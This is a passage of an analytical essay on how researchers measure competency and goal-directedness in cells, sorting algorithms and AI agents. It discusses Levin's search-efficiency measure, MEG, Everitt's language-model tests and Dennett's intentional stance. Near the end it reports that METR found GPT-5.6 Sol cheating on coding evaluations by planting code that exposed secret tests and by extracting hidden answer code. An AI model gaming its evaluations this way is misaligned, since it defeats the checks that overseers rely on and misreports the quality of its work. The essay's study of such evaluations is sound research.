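The model also leaves out partial success. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10 billion combinations, and a thief who tries them at random probably won't open it in his lifetime. If each dial clicks at the right digit, he can open it in at most 100 tries. Similarly, a cell exposed to barium that makes one helpful change might survive a little longer, which would act as a click. Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that using the clicks is the competency they want to measure. That is fair, but a child who turned each dial until it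 clicked would get a K of at least 8. A high K shows that a system isn't searching blindly, but it doesn't show how clever the system's method is.

The cells may not have searched much. The researchers compared gene activity in finished heads, so nobody knows how many combinations the cells tried on the way. Planarians might have inherited a general response to a disturbed ion balance that happens to work against barium. Their K would still be 21, because the formula doesn't depend on where the solution came from. Sampling the tissue every few days between the loss of the old head and the completion of the new one would help test this. If the cells were searching, some of them should pass through combinations that fail.

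The horizon has a similar weakness. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the worm a horizon of about 22,000 steps, compared with 1 for the amoeba, and call this an expansion of four orders of magnitude in "predictive depth". They get the worm's figure by dividing a 6-hour phase of the neoblast's cycle by a step of one second. With a step of 6 hours, the worm's horizon would also be 1. A process can also take time without predicting anything, as when a kettle takes three minutes to boil. Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that their horizon estimates are educated guesses.

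### Learning in single cells

An amoeba can have a K of 2 without having learned anything. If a cell learned, we would expect its K to rise with practice. For example, if it took 1,000 seconds to find food on its first attempt and 100 seconds on its tenth, its K would have risen by 1.

Researchers disagree about whether single cells are capable of associative learning, in which an organism comes to treat one event as a signal for another, as Pavlov's dogs did when they salivated at a sound that had come before food. To test this, an experimenter might pair a flash of light with an electric shock and see whether the cell later reacts to light alone. The experiment also needs a comparison group that gets the same flashes and shocks at unrelated times, because shocks might make a cell more reactive in general. Ignacio Loy and colleagues reviewed such experiments in 2021 and concluded that the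 evidence for associative learning in single-celled organisms has clear limits and that some of the findings don't replicate. Their examples include the bacterium *E. coli*, the pond organism *Paramecium* and the slime mould *Physarum*.

Chis-Ciure and Levin grant that experiments on unfamiliar kinds of intelligence are difficult, and they welcome corrections of this sort, but they think the wider body of results on cells and tissues still justifies optimism. They also quote Lars Chittka, who studies bee minds and argues that no clear line separates simple conditioning from cognition. Chittka points out that neural circuits that can form simple associations can also learn basic rules.

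Chittka's argument that the line between conditioning and cognition is blurred doesn't show that *Paramecium* can be conditioned. If it can, that conditioning might count as cognition, but the argument concerns neurons, which *Paramecium* doesn't have. Results from tissues don't help much either, since a planarian regrowing a head is little evidence that a bacterium can associate two events. The best reply would be successful replications with proper comparison groups. Until then, behavior such as following a gradient is safer evidence of competency in single cells, because experimenters can measure it without assuming that the cell has learned.

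### Numbers that sort themselves

Cells are so complicated that a hidden mechanism could always explain what they do. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for competency in a system too simple to contain one. They used three methods that computer science students learn for sorting a list of numbers. Sorting stands in for development, in which a tadpole's organs end up in the right order from front to back.

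Zhang and colleagues made two changes to the usual sorting methods. First, they made each number a "cell" that follows its own rule, whereas normally one program reads the whole list and moves the numbers. In their version of bubble sort, a cell compares itself with a neighbour and swaps places if the two are in the wrong order. Second, they "froze" up to three cells. Some frozen cells couldn't start a swap, but a neighbour could still move them. Others couldn't move at all.

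The cells tolerated damage better than the ordinary programs did. When three cells could not move at all, the self-sorting bubble sort finished with an average of 5.4 cells out of order, and selection sort with 2.9. When the cells lacked only the ability to start a swap, the ranking reversed, with 2.6 errors for bubble sort and 13.2 for selection sort. Competency in this model therefore depends on the kind of damage as well as the sorting method.

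Zhang and colleagues also report that the lists show *delayed gratification*, the ability to move away from a goal for the sake of later gains, like the dog at the fence. They measure progress by sortedness, the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell on their left (the first cell always counts). Whenever sortedness drops and then recovers, the score is

D = (rise − drop) / drop.

If sortedness falls from 60% to 55% and then climbs to 62%, D is (7 − 5) / 5 = 0.4.

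A random walker also moves backwards some of the time, so they checked whether the score depends on obstacles. For bubble sort, it rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Selection sort had the highest scores but no clear trend. They conclude that bubble sort and insertion sort backtrack in response to context, although none of the rules includes an instruction to backtrack or a check on whether a move has helped.

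These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the algorithms get most of their score even without frozen cells. Frozen cells account for about a third of bubble sort's top score and less than a tenth of insertion sort's. An example with a list of four numbers shows where the rest comes from.

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
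| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

At the start, the only neighbours in the wrong order are 4 and 1, so swapping them is the only move bubble sort allows. Sortedness drops by 25 points and then rises by 50, so D is 1. But no cell passed up an easier gain, because none was available. The count in the last column includes pairs that aren't neighbours, and by that count every swap brings the list closer to its goal.

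The same is true of longer lists. In bubble sort and insertion sort, every swap exchanges two neighbours that are in the wrong order, which reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order by exactly one, with or without frozen cells. A random list of 100 numbers has 100 × 99 / 4 = 2,475 such pairs on average, so sorting it should take about 2,475 swaps if no swap increases their number. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 2,449 swaps for bubble sort and 2,483 for insertion sort.

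So the label doesn't fit, at least for the two methods whose scores rose with obstacles. The dog at the fence goes round when it could keep pushing towards its goal, but the numbers never have that choice. Frozen cells do make sortedness dip more, but they may do so only by changing the order of the swaps. The self-sorting lists also end up with fewer errors when some of their parts are broken, which is better evidence of competency.

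In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that followed different rules. Cells with the same rule tended to gather while the list was being sorted, although no cell could detect another's rule. When bubble sort and selection sort were mixed, the share of neighbours with matching rules rose from 50% to a peak of 72%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that faster cells reach their places first and so end up side by side, but they also describe such behaviour as aiming for a particular value. Nobody separated the clustered cells to see whether they would gather again, so the experiment gives no reason to call the clustering a goal.

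The sorting study also shows a limit on K's usefulness. A hundred numbers can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, so a program that swapped neighbours at random would need roughly that many swaps to sort them. Bubble sort needs 2,449, which gives it a K of about 155. Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to place amoebae, planarians and the vertebrate brain on one scale, but bubble sort, a slow and elementary method, scores far above a planarian, whose K is 21. These values mostly reflect the sizes of the unrelated spaces being searched.

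Comparing two systems in the same space works much better. The random walker takes the same number of steps for both, so the difference in K depends only on how many steps each system takes. Ordinary bubble sort takes 1.5 times as many steps as the self-sorting version if we count both comparisons and swaps, a difference in K of 0.18, but there is no significant difference if we count only swaps. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether to count comparisons, but she needs a null model only when the spaces differ, which is where the null model is hardest to defend.

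### Reward across many worlds, and the price of a skill

AI researchers have tried to measure competency without tying it to one space. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, notes that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence from the literature. Legg and Hutter also proposed a formal measure of their own in 2007. They imagine putting an agent into every environment that a computer could simulate and adding up the reward it earns, with more weight on simple environments:

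Υ = Σ 2^(−L) × V

V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit in L halves the environment's weight.

For example, suppose there are only two environments, one 3 bits long with a weight of 1/8 and one 10 bits long with a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one scores about 0.113. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores only 0.063. Legg and Hutter want an agent to do well broadly before it gets much credit for a difficult speciality. An amoeba that follows one chemical would therefore score badly, no matter how large its dish is.

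Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment. The weights also depend on the programming language. Υ ignores the resources an agent uses, so an agent that thinks for a century before each move scores the same as one that moves immediately, if both earn the same reward. K counts these resources carefully, but only in one space at a time. Neither measures how strongly a system pursues a goal it is able to reach, which requires separate tests.

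In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring skill, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher on a task if the task is less like what it has met before and if it needed less relevant knowledge and experience. If two programs start with similar knowledge and both reach a 90% win rate at a new board game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million, the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's measure.

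If the planarian's response to barium is inherited, Chollet would count it as built-in knowledge and give the worm little credit for it. K counts the response in full either way, so it combines the results of millions of years of evolution with those of the worm's own 37-day search. Measuring the combination is legitimate, but it doesn't show how well the worm handles something new.

Choi offers another way to distinguish a stored answer from a general ability. He divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of its full description in bits. A lookup table grows with every answer it stores, so its ratio shrinks towards zero. A multiplication program stays the same length however large the numbers are, so its ratio grows without limit. On this view, a system knows a subject when one fixed mechanism handles an endless range of cases. Choi accepts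 that the ratio's absolute value means little, since a single logic gate scores higher than a human brain on the gate's own narrow task. One way to apply his criterion to the planarian would be to expose the worms to a series of unrelated poisons. If the worms adapted to most of the poisons, a stock of separate inherited answers would be a less likely explanation.

### Where the system ends

All of these measures assume that we know what the system is. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with small puzzles and games meant to be new to them. In its ARC-AGI-3 test, players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and aim of each game by playing. People can solve all the games.

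To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play stays in view. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 95% with one that uses the model developer's own features for managing what stays in view.

If the system is the model alone, the 35-point difference comes from outside help, like a map given to someone in a maze. If the system includes the model's memory management, the standard harness removes one of its working parts. This wider boundary has some merit, because nobody tests human players without their memory. But the 60% is the better figure for comparing models, since otherwise a company could raise its model's score by writing better software around it.

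The same choice of where the system ends affects K. Software that discards useless parts of the record saves moves, which raises the K of the larger system. If we treat the software as part of the environment, the random player has it too, and some of that advantage may disappear. An animal's boundary usually seems to be its skin, but not always. An amoeba that follows a trail of cyclic AMP laid down by other amoebae searches efficiently partly because of them, so we have to decide whether they are part of the system before calculating its K.

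## Measuring goal-directedness in artificial agents

A test that scores only results can't show whether an agent that fails lacks the ability or isn't pursuing the goal. For example, a chess program that loses nearly every game might be a weak program trying to win, or a strong one set to lose so that a child can enjoy beating it. Its power use doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

AI researchers have tried to avoid this problem by changing the effects of an agent's actions, measuring how well a goal predicts its behaviour, and comparing its performance with what it is able to do.

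### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug made for the job, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is different, because it would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

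In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and heads left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it heads for only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, its chance is 0.3. An experimenter can change how slippery the floor is, how often the cheese is on the right, or both.

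| Chance of going the intended way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants the cheese should head right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. A mouse that merely likes turning right will head right in all four, so the first row alone can't distinguish them. If the experimenter moves the cheese once without warning, even a mouse that wants it will go the wrong way, so she has to keep the new arrangement for many trials while the mouse learns it.

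The same method separates ends from means. Suppose the experimenter now gives the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it ends up. If the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents in a system. The experimenter lists the variables, then tests every pair by varying one and checking whether the other changes while all the rest are held fixed. The mouse example has six variables: the mouse's choice, its position, whether it gets the cheese, and the rule that governs each of these. Even if each variable had only two settings, the search could take 6 × 2⁵ = 192 experimental conditions, not counting any tests to separate ends from means.

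The proof that the procedure gives the right answer relies on strong assumptions, including that every agent makes the best possible choice in every altered situation. A mouse that wanted the cheese but couldn't work out the effect of the ice might look just like the mouse that likes turning right, so the procedure doesn't distinguish a system that is unable to adapt from one that has no reason to.

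An ordinary thermostat fails the test, so it isn't an agent by this definition, although Levin and Resnik count it as one. If somebody replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the machine on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would probably have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the replacement. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore does count as an agent.

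"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, the training process is an agent because it would produce different behaviour in a different environment. The finished program generally isn't, because it no longer learns. Language models are a less clear case. Their training has finished too, but if a user writes in the prompt that the "left" command now moves a robot to the right, a capable model will usually swap the commands. By this definition, a language model seems to be an agent whenever it can read about such a change or notice it.

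### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal definition gives a yes or a no, which doesn't suit people who think that agency comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also object that the answer depends on how somebody draws the model. Kenton's procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller includes separate variables for the rules that govern the ice and the cheese. If she leaves them out, the same mouse is no longer an agent. (MacDermott worked on both papers.)

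MacDermott and colleagues start instead from Dennett's intentional stance, according to which we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much it helps. They represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent would value it. MEG allows for any level of success, because a single mistake would refute a prediction that the agent always takes the best option. At each level, they model the agent as acting as randomly as possible while still doing that well, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and its success.

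For a single choice, this gives

P(option) = exp(β × U(option)) / the sum of exp(β × U) over all the options.

U is the utility that the agent can expect from an option, and β is how reliably it chooses the better ones. If β is 0 it chooses at random, and if β is very large it nearly always chooses the best. With n options, the score is

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(chosen option) − ln(1/n)].

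The first term measures how well the goal predicts the choice, and the second measures how well a random guess would do. If the agent makes several choices, the terms are summed across them.

Suppose a mouse can go towards the cheese, with a utility of 1, or away from it, with a utility of −1. If it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best β is about 1.1, which predicts that percentage. The score is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5, or about 0.37.

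| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 (ln 2) |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that avoids cheese 90% of the time is just as predictable as one that seeks it that often. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance.

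The score measures evidence that the behaviour isn't random. After ten choices by the 90% mouse, its record is typically about 40 times more probable if it is pursuing the goal than if it is guessing at random. For a mouse that always chooses correctly, the record is 1,024 (2¹⁰) times more probable. A choice among more options can provide more evidence, so an agent that always picks the best of 100 options scores 4.6 per choice, compared with 0.69 for one that always picks the better of two. Like the search efficiency K, MEG therefore works best for comparing systems in the same environment.

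MEG has some sensible properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A system scores 0 for any goal that its actions can't affect, such as the sun rising.

The rock in the pipe is a harder case for MEG than for the causal definition. If we treat the rock as choosing between blocking the water and letting it through, it always "chooses" to block it and scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG applies only to the circumstances in which the system was observed. They suggest that changing those circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour.

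### Any behaviour maximises something

A more basic difficulty is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If a man spends the afternoon twitching his left thumb at irregular intervals, we can define a function that assigns 1 to exactly that series of twitches and 0 to everything else, and his behaviour maximises it. A measure of goal-directedness that allows such functions will give a high score to every system that behaves in a fixed way, so the score will be uninformative.

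MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the utility depend only on variables other than the system's own actions, such as its final position. Suppose a robot in a long corridor always makes the same ten moves: right, right, left, right, left, right, right, left, left, right. It finishes two squares to the right of where it started. If the utility can depend on the moves, one function predicts all ten, and the robot gets the maximum score of 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9.

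If the utility can depend only on the final square, it predicts the first robot's moves less well. Of the 1,024 possible series of ten moves, 210 finish on that robot's final square, so the best prediction spreads its probability evenly over all 210. The score falls to ln(1,024 / 210), or about 1.6. A robot that walks ten squares straight to the right still gets 6.9, because only one series of moves finishes there. This is the distinction we wanted, since only the second robot looks as if it is going somewhere.

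The solution depends on the researcher choosing the right variables. If the utility can depend on where the robot is after every move, the first robot scores 6.9 again, because its positions reveal its moves. If the researcher leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score will be too low. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal. They also say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative, since that text is its action. Some critics doubt that any such measure is objective, as the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) suggests.

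The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Wind sometimes blows the agent towards the drop. An optimal agent had a MEG score of 37.8 when the goal was a single square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when the goal was widened to two, three and four squares. Reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it, because more kinds of behaviour lead there.

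They also searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, without supplying the official goal. The scores then stayed between 32 and 36 for all four sizes. The agents kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted their moves better. Testing only the official goal would have underestimated how goal-directed the agents were.

MEG is very sensitive to mistakes. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the official goal, and one that did so half the time scored 0.2. This may be partly because the formula predicts fewer serious mistakes than minor ones, whereas these agents moved at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

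Another way to avoid the triviality problem is to penalise complicated utility functions. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do something similar by testing whether behaviour is nearly optimal for a *sparse* reward function, which rewards only a few states. A traveller needs only a function that rewards arriving, whereas the thumb-twitcher needs one that rewards every twitch. One version of their score divides the probability of the behaviour if it were optimised for a sparse reward by its probability if it were chosen at random.

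In small simulated worlds, a program that learned to estimate this kind of ratio relied mostly on whether the agent got stuck in one state and how many other states it could reach. Xu and Rivera also trained some copies of Llama 2, Meta's language model, on one word-piece in each text and others on all of them. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by their internal activity, even on a different set of texts. This shows that the two kinds of training affect internal activity differently, but not that one group pursues goals more than the other.

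### What the agent could have done

MEG can't tell whether a mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time has a poor sense of smell or isn't very hungry. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this criticism of earlier measures in general, including two that Everitt himself had worked on. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

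goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random).

"Actual" is the agent's average performance, "random" is what it would get by acting at random, and "full use" is what it would get by making full use of its abilities. If these are 24, 10 and 30, the score is (24 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.7. An agent with different abilities could also average 24 but get a very different score.

| Actual | Random | Full use | Goal-directedness |
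|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 10 | 30 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 10 | 45 | 0.4 |

The first agent is the least able of the three but does everything it can. A score above 1 would mean that the experimenter had underestimated the agent's abilities.

The full-use figure is hard to find. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into steps, tested the model on each step separately, and calculated how well it should do on the full task if it performed every step as well as it had in those tests. They used Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. The model types commands to measure, pick up and stack the blocks.

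| Task | What the model has to do | Steps tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower it can from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same three steps, and building |
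| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first | All five steps |

In Plan and Execute, a random action replaced the model's own action 20% of the time, and an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appeared 20% of the time.

Each measurement had a typical random error of 10%, so one reading of an 8-centimetre block would be off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2. The models could take as many readings as they liked. To find the full-use figure for Information Gathering, the researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a model that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. For the random figure, they simulated picking two blocks at random.

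They tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google DeepMind's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task were within the margin of error.

The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them, so it built poor towers.

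The measure separated goal-directedness from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when that was the only task, but no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness on Plan and Execute was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but their goal-directedness scores were very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted.

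The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, they also ranked in a similar order on a test of whether they would start again after the researchers knocked down a half-built tower. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. But all of these tests involve stacking blocks, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of settings.

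Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly improved its performance on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell far short of what its abilities would have allowed.

### Lack of ability or lack of effort

The models' results may reflect a lack of effort, but there are other possible explanations, such as confusion caused by a long conversation. Everitt and colleagues tested for this confusion in the Gemini models by leading them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so the length of the conversation wasn't the main problem.

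This check doesn't rule out a lack of some other ability. A cook who can chop, fry and make a sauce may still burn the onions when she has to do all three at once, and we wouldn't conclude that she didn't care about them. The researchers led the models through the steps, so the models didn't have to decide when to stop measuring and move on. If we count making that decision as an ability, part of the models' apparent lack of goal-directedness is a lack of skill. Everitt and colleagues reply that the models nearly always knew what the steps were, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did write that it should measure again. But on every task except Information Gathering, the researchers had to remind models that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

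The method also assumes that a model tries harder at a small task than at a large one. Suppose a model could reach 45 with full effort but is careless in the separate tests, which lowers its calculated full-use figure to 30. If it then scores 24 on the full task, its goal-directedness will appear to be 0.7 when it is really 0.4. A model that was equally careless in the separate tests and the full task could get a perfect score.

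Finally, a model may be pursuing a goal other than the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues measure directedness only towards the prompted goal, and note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that stops after one reading could be pursuing the goal it was trained on very well.

All eight models are now several generations old. The study also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the simulator's replies. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026, although researchers could apply the same method to them.

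Researchers can learn more about a model's failures by examining its internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose internal activity anyone can inspect, to find its way to a goal through grids with walls. Its moves got worse as the grids got larger and the walls denser. They then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid, as the model seemed to represent it, from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps got about 70% of the squares right, and tended to show the goal in roughly the correct place but the walls poorly.

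On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if its map had been accurate. This suggests that many of its failures came from a poor map of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. However, some moves will fit a wrong map by luck. In the densest mazes, only one of the four directions leads towards the goal, so a random move would fit the map about 25% of the time, compared with 37.4% of the model's wrong moves. In grids with few walls, two directions are often equally good, so luck might account for up to 50%, compared with 88.4% for the model.

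It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the researchers found. Its moves changed only when they altered its internal activity in every layer at once. Researchers may be able to read a map in a model's activity even if the map plays little part in choosing the model's moves.

In the same experiments, another object sometimes drew the model away from its stated goal. When a grid contained a key but no door, the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A better map wouldn't have corrected this. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training texts that keys matter in games.

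Other researchers score an agent's pursuit of a goal separately from its ability to achieve it. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of AI agents that operate computers, uses a language model to judge, from each agent's reasoning and actions, whether the agent showed an undesirable intention and whether it fully carried that intention out. This distinguishes an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails from one that never tries, although the judgment about intention relies on the agent's stated reasoning being a fair guide to what it is doing.

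### A competency score needs a goal

An ordinary competency score also depends on what the tester counts as the goal. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that depended almost entirely on that choice (METR, 2026).

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected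 answer.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

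The same record can give three different success rates, depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks, solves 8 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails the other 6. Its success rate is 40% (8 of 20) if cheating counts as failure, 70% (14 of 20) if it counts as success, and 57% (8 of 14) if the attempts with cheating are excluded. More runs would make each figure more precise, but we would still have to decide how to count the cheating.

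A run that steals the answer fails if the goal is to write a working program, but succeeds if the goal is to pass the checks. If the model's end is a high score, getting around the rules is like James's Romeo getting past the wall, because the model reaches the same end by a different path. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which makes sense because people who use the model want working programs. The resulting figure of 11.3 hours therefore measures how well Sol does what METR asked, and may underestimate what Sol is able to do.

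We also can't use the rule to determine what Sol was pursuing. METR thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating might come from a misunderstanding of what the task allowed. Following the causal approach, a researcher could leave the same loopholes in place but tell the model that a person will read its code and that the automatic checks won't count. If Sol stopped using the loopholes, that would be good evidence that it had been using them to raise its score. If it kept using them, it might have misunderstood the task, learned a habit that no longer depended on the score, or disbelieved the researcher. The last is a real possibility because METR found that Sol reasoned a good deal about the evaluation itself.

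## Whether goals belong to the system or to the observer's model

Two people could read the record of GPT-5.6 Sol's coding runs, agree about every command it typed, and still disagree about its goal. One might say it was trying to get a high score, and the other that it was trying to write working programs but misread the rules. More tests could help them decide, but only if there is a fact about which goal it had. If a goal is just a way of describing behaviour, perhaps each of them has picked the description that suits her.

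### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If something stops the clock from working as designed, such as being filled with liquid helium, we have to go back to physics. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

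Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. By the same reasoning, a system has a goal when treating it as having that goal predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

We need to compare the predictions we get by attributing a goal with those we could make without it. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and invented the desire to fit. In chess, the intentional stance improves our predictions. If a player has 30 legal moves and only six have any merit, our chance of guessing the next move rises from 1 in 30 to 1 in 6.

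But "better" might depend on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything we do from the motions of our particles. They would gain no accuracy by treating us as having goals, so it seems that for them we would have none.

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real regularity. They could watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone, yet not see that countless other finger movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. He says we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is "perfectly objective".

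This is a good reply, though it changes the criterion a little, because the criterion must now consider how much calculation a prediction takes as well as how accurate it is. The Martians' physics is already perfectly accurate, so the stance can only save them calculation. A woman who hears a neighbour's husband say that he is bringing his boss to dinner can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it. A Martian using physics would have to calculate what happens at every junction on the route.

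### Real patterns

Dennett's critics suspected that he had turned beliefs and goals into useful fictions. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) compares beliefs and goals with centres of gravity, which physicists use all the time although nobody can see or touch them. It contrasts centres of gravity with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock Dennett has ever lost, which is just as precisely defined but useless.

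In "Real Patterns", Dennett uses data compression to define when a pattern is real. He printed frames of 900 dots, in alternating groups of ten black and ten white, and changed some of the dots at random. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a shorter description reproduces the frame exactly, the frame contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

Suppose describing the stripes takes 50 bits. We then have to say which dots are wrong, either by listing their positions at about 10 bits each or by using the most efficient code possible.

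| Share of dots that are wrong | Stripes plus a list of wrong dots | Stripes plus the most efficient code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140 bits | about 120 bits |
| 25% | 2,300 bits | about 780 bits |
| 50% | 4,550 bits | about 950 bits |

When a quarter of the dots are wrong, an observer who only knows how to list the wrong dots would conclude that there is no pattern. She would be mistaken, because a better code can describe the image in fewer than the 900 bits needed to record every dot. When half the dots are wrong, no code based on the stripes saves any bits. An observer can therefore be wrong about whether a pattern exists, which would be impossible if patterns existed only in her description.

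A goal can be a real pattern in the same way. Dennett's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. An arrangement of roughly ten trillion squares could in principle run a chess program. Every square is visible, and one rule predicts all their changes. But someone who realised that the squares were playing chess could often work out the next move in her head, instead of tracking trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. She would sometimes be wrong, since the program might play badly.

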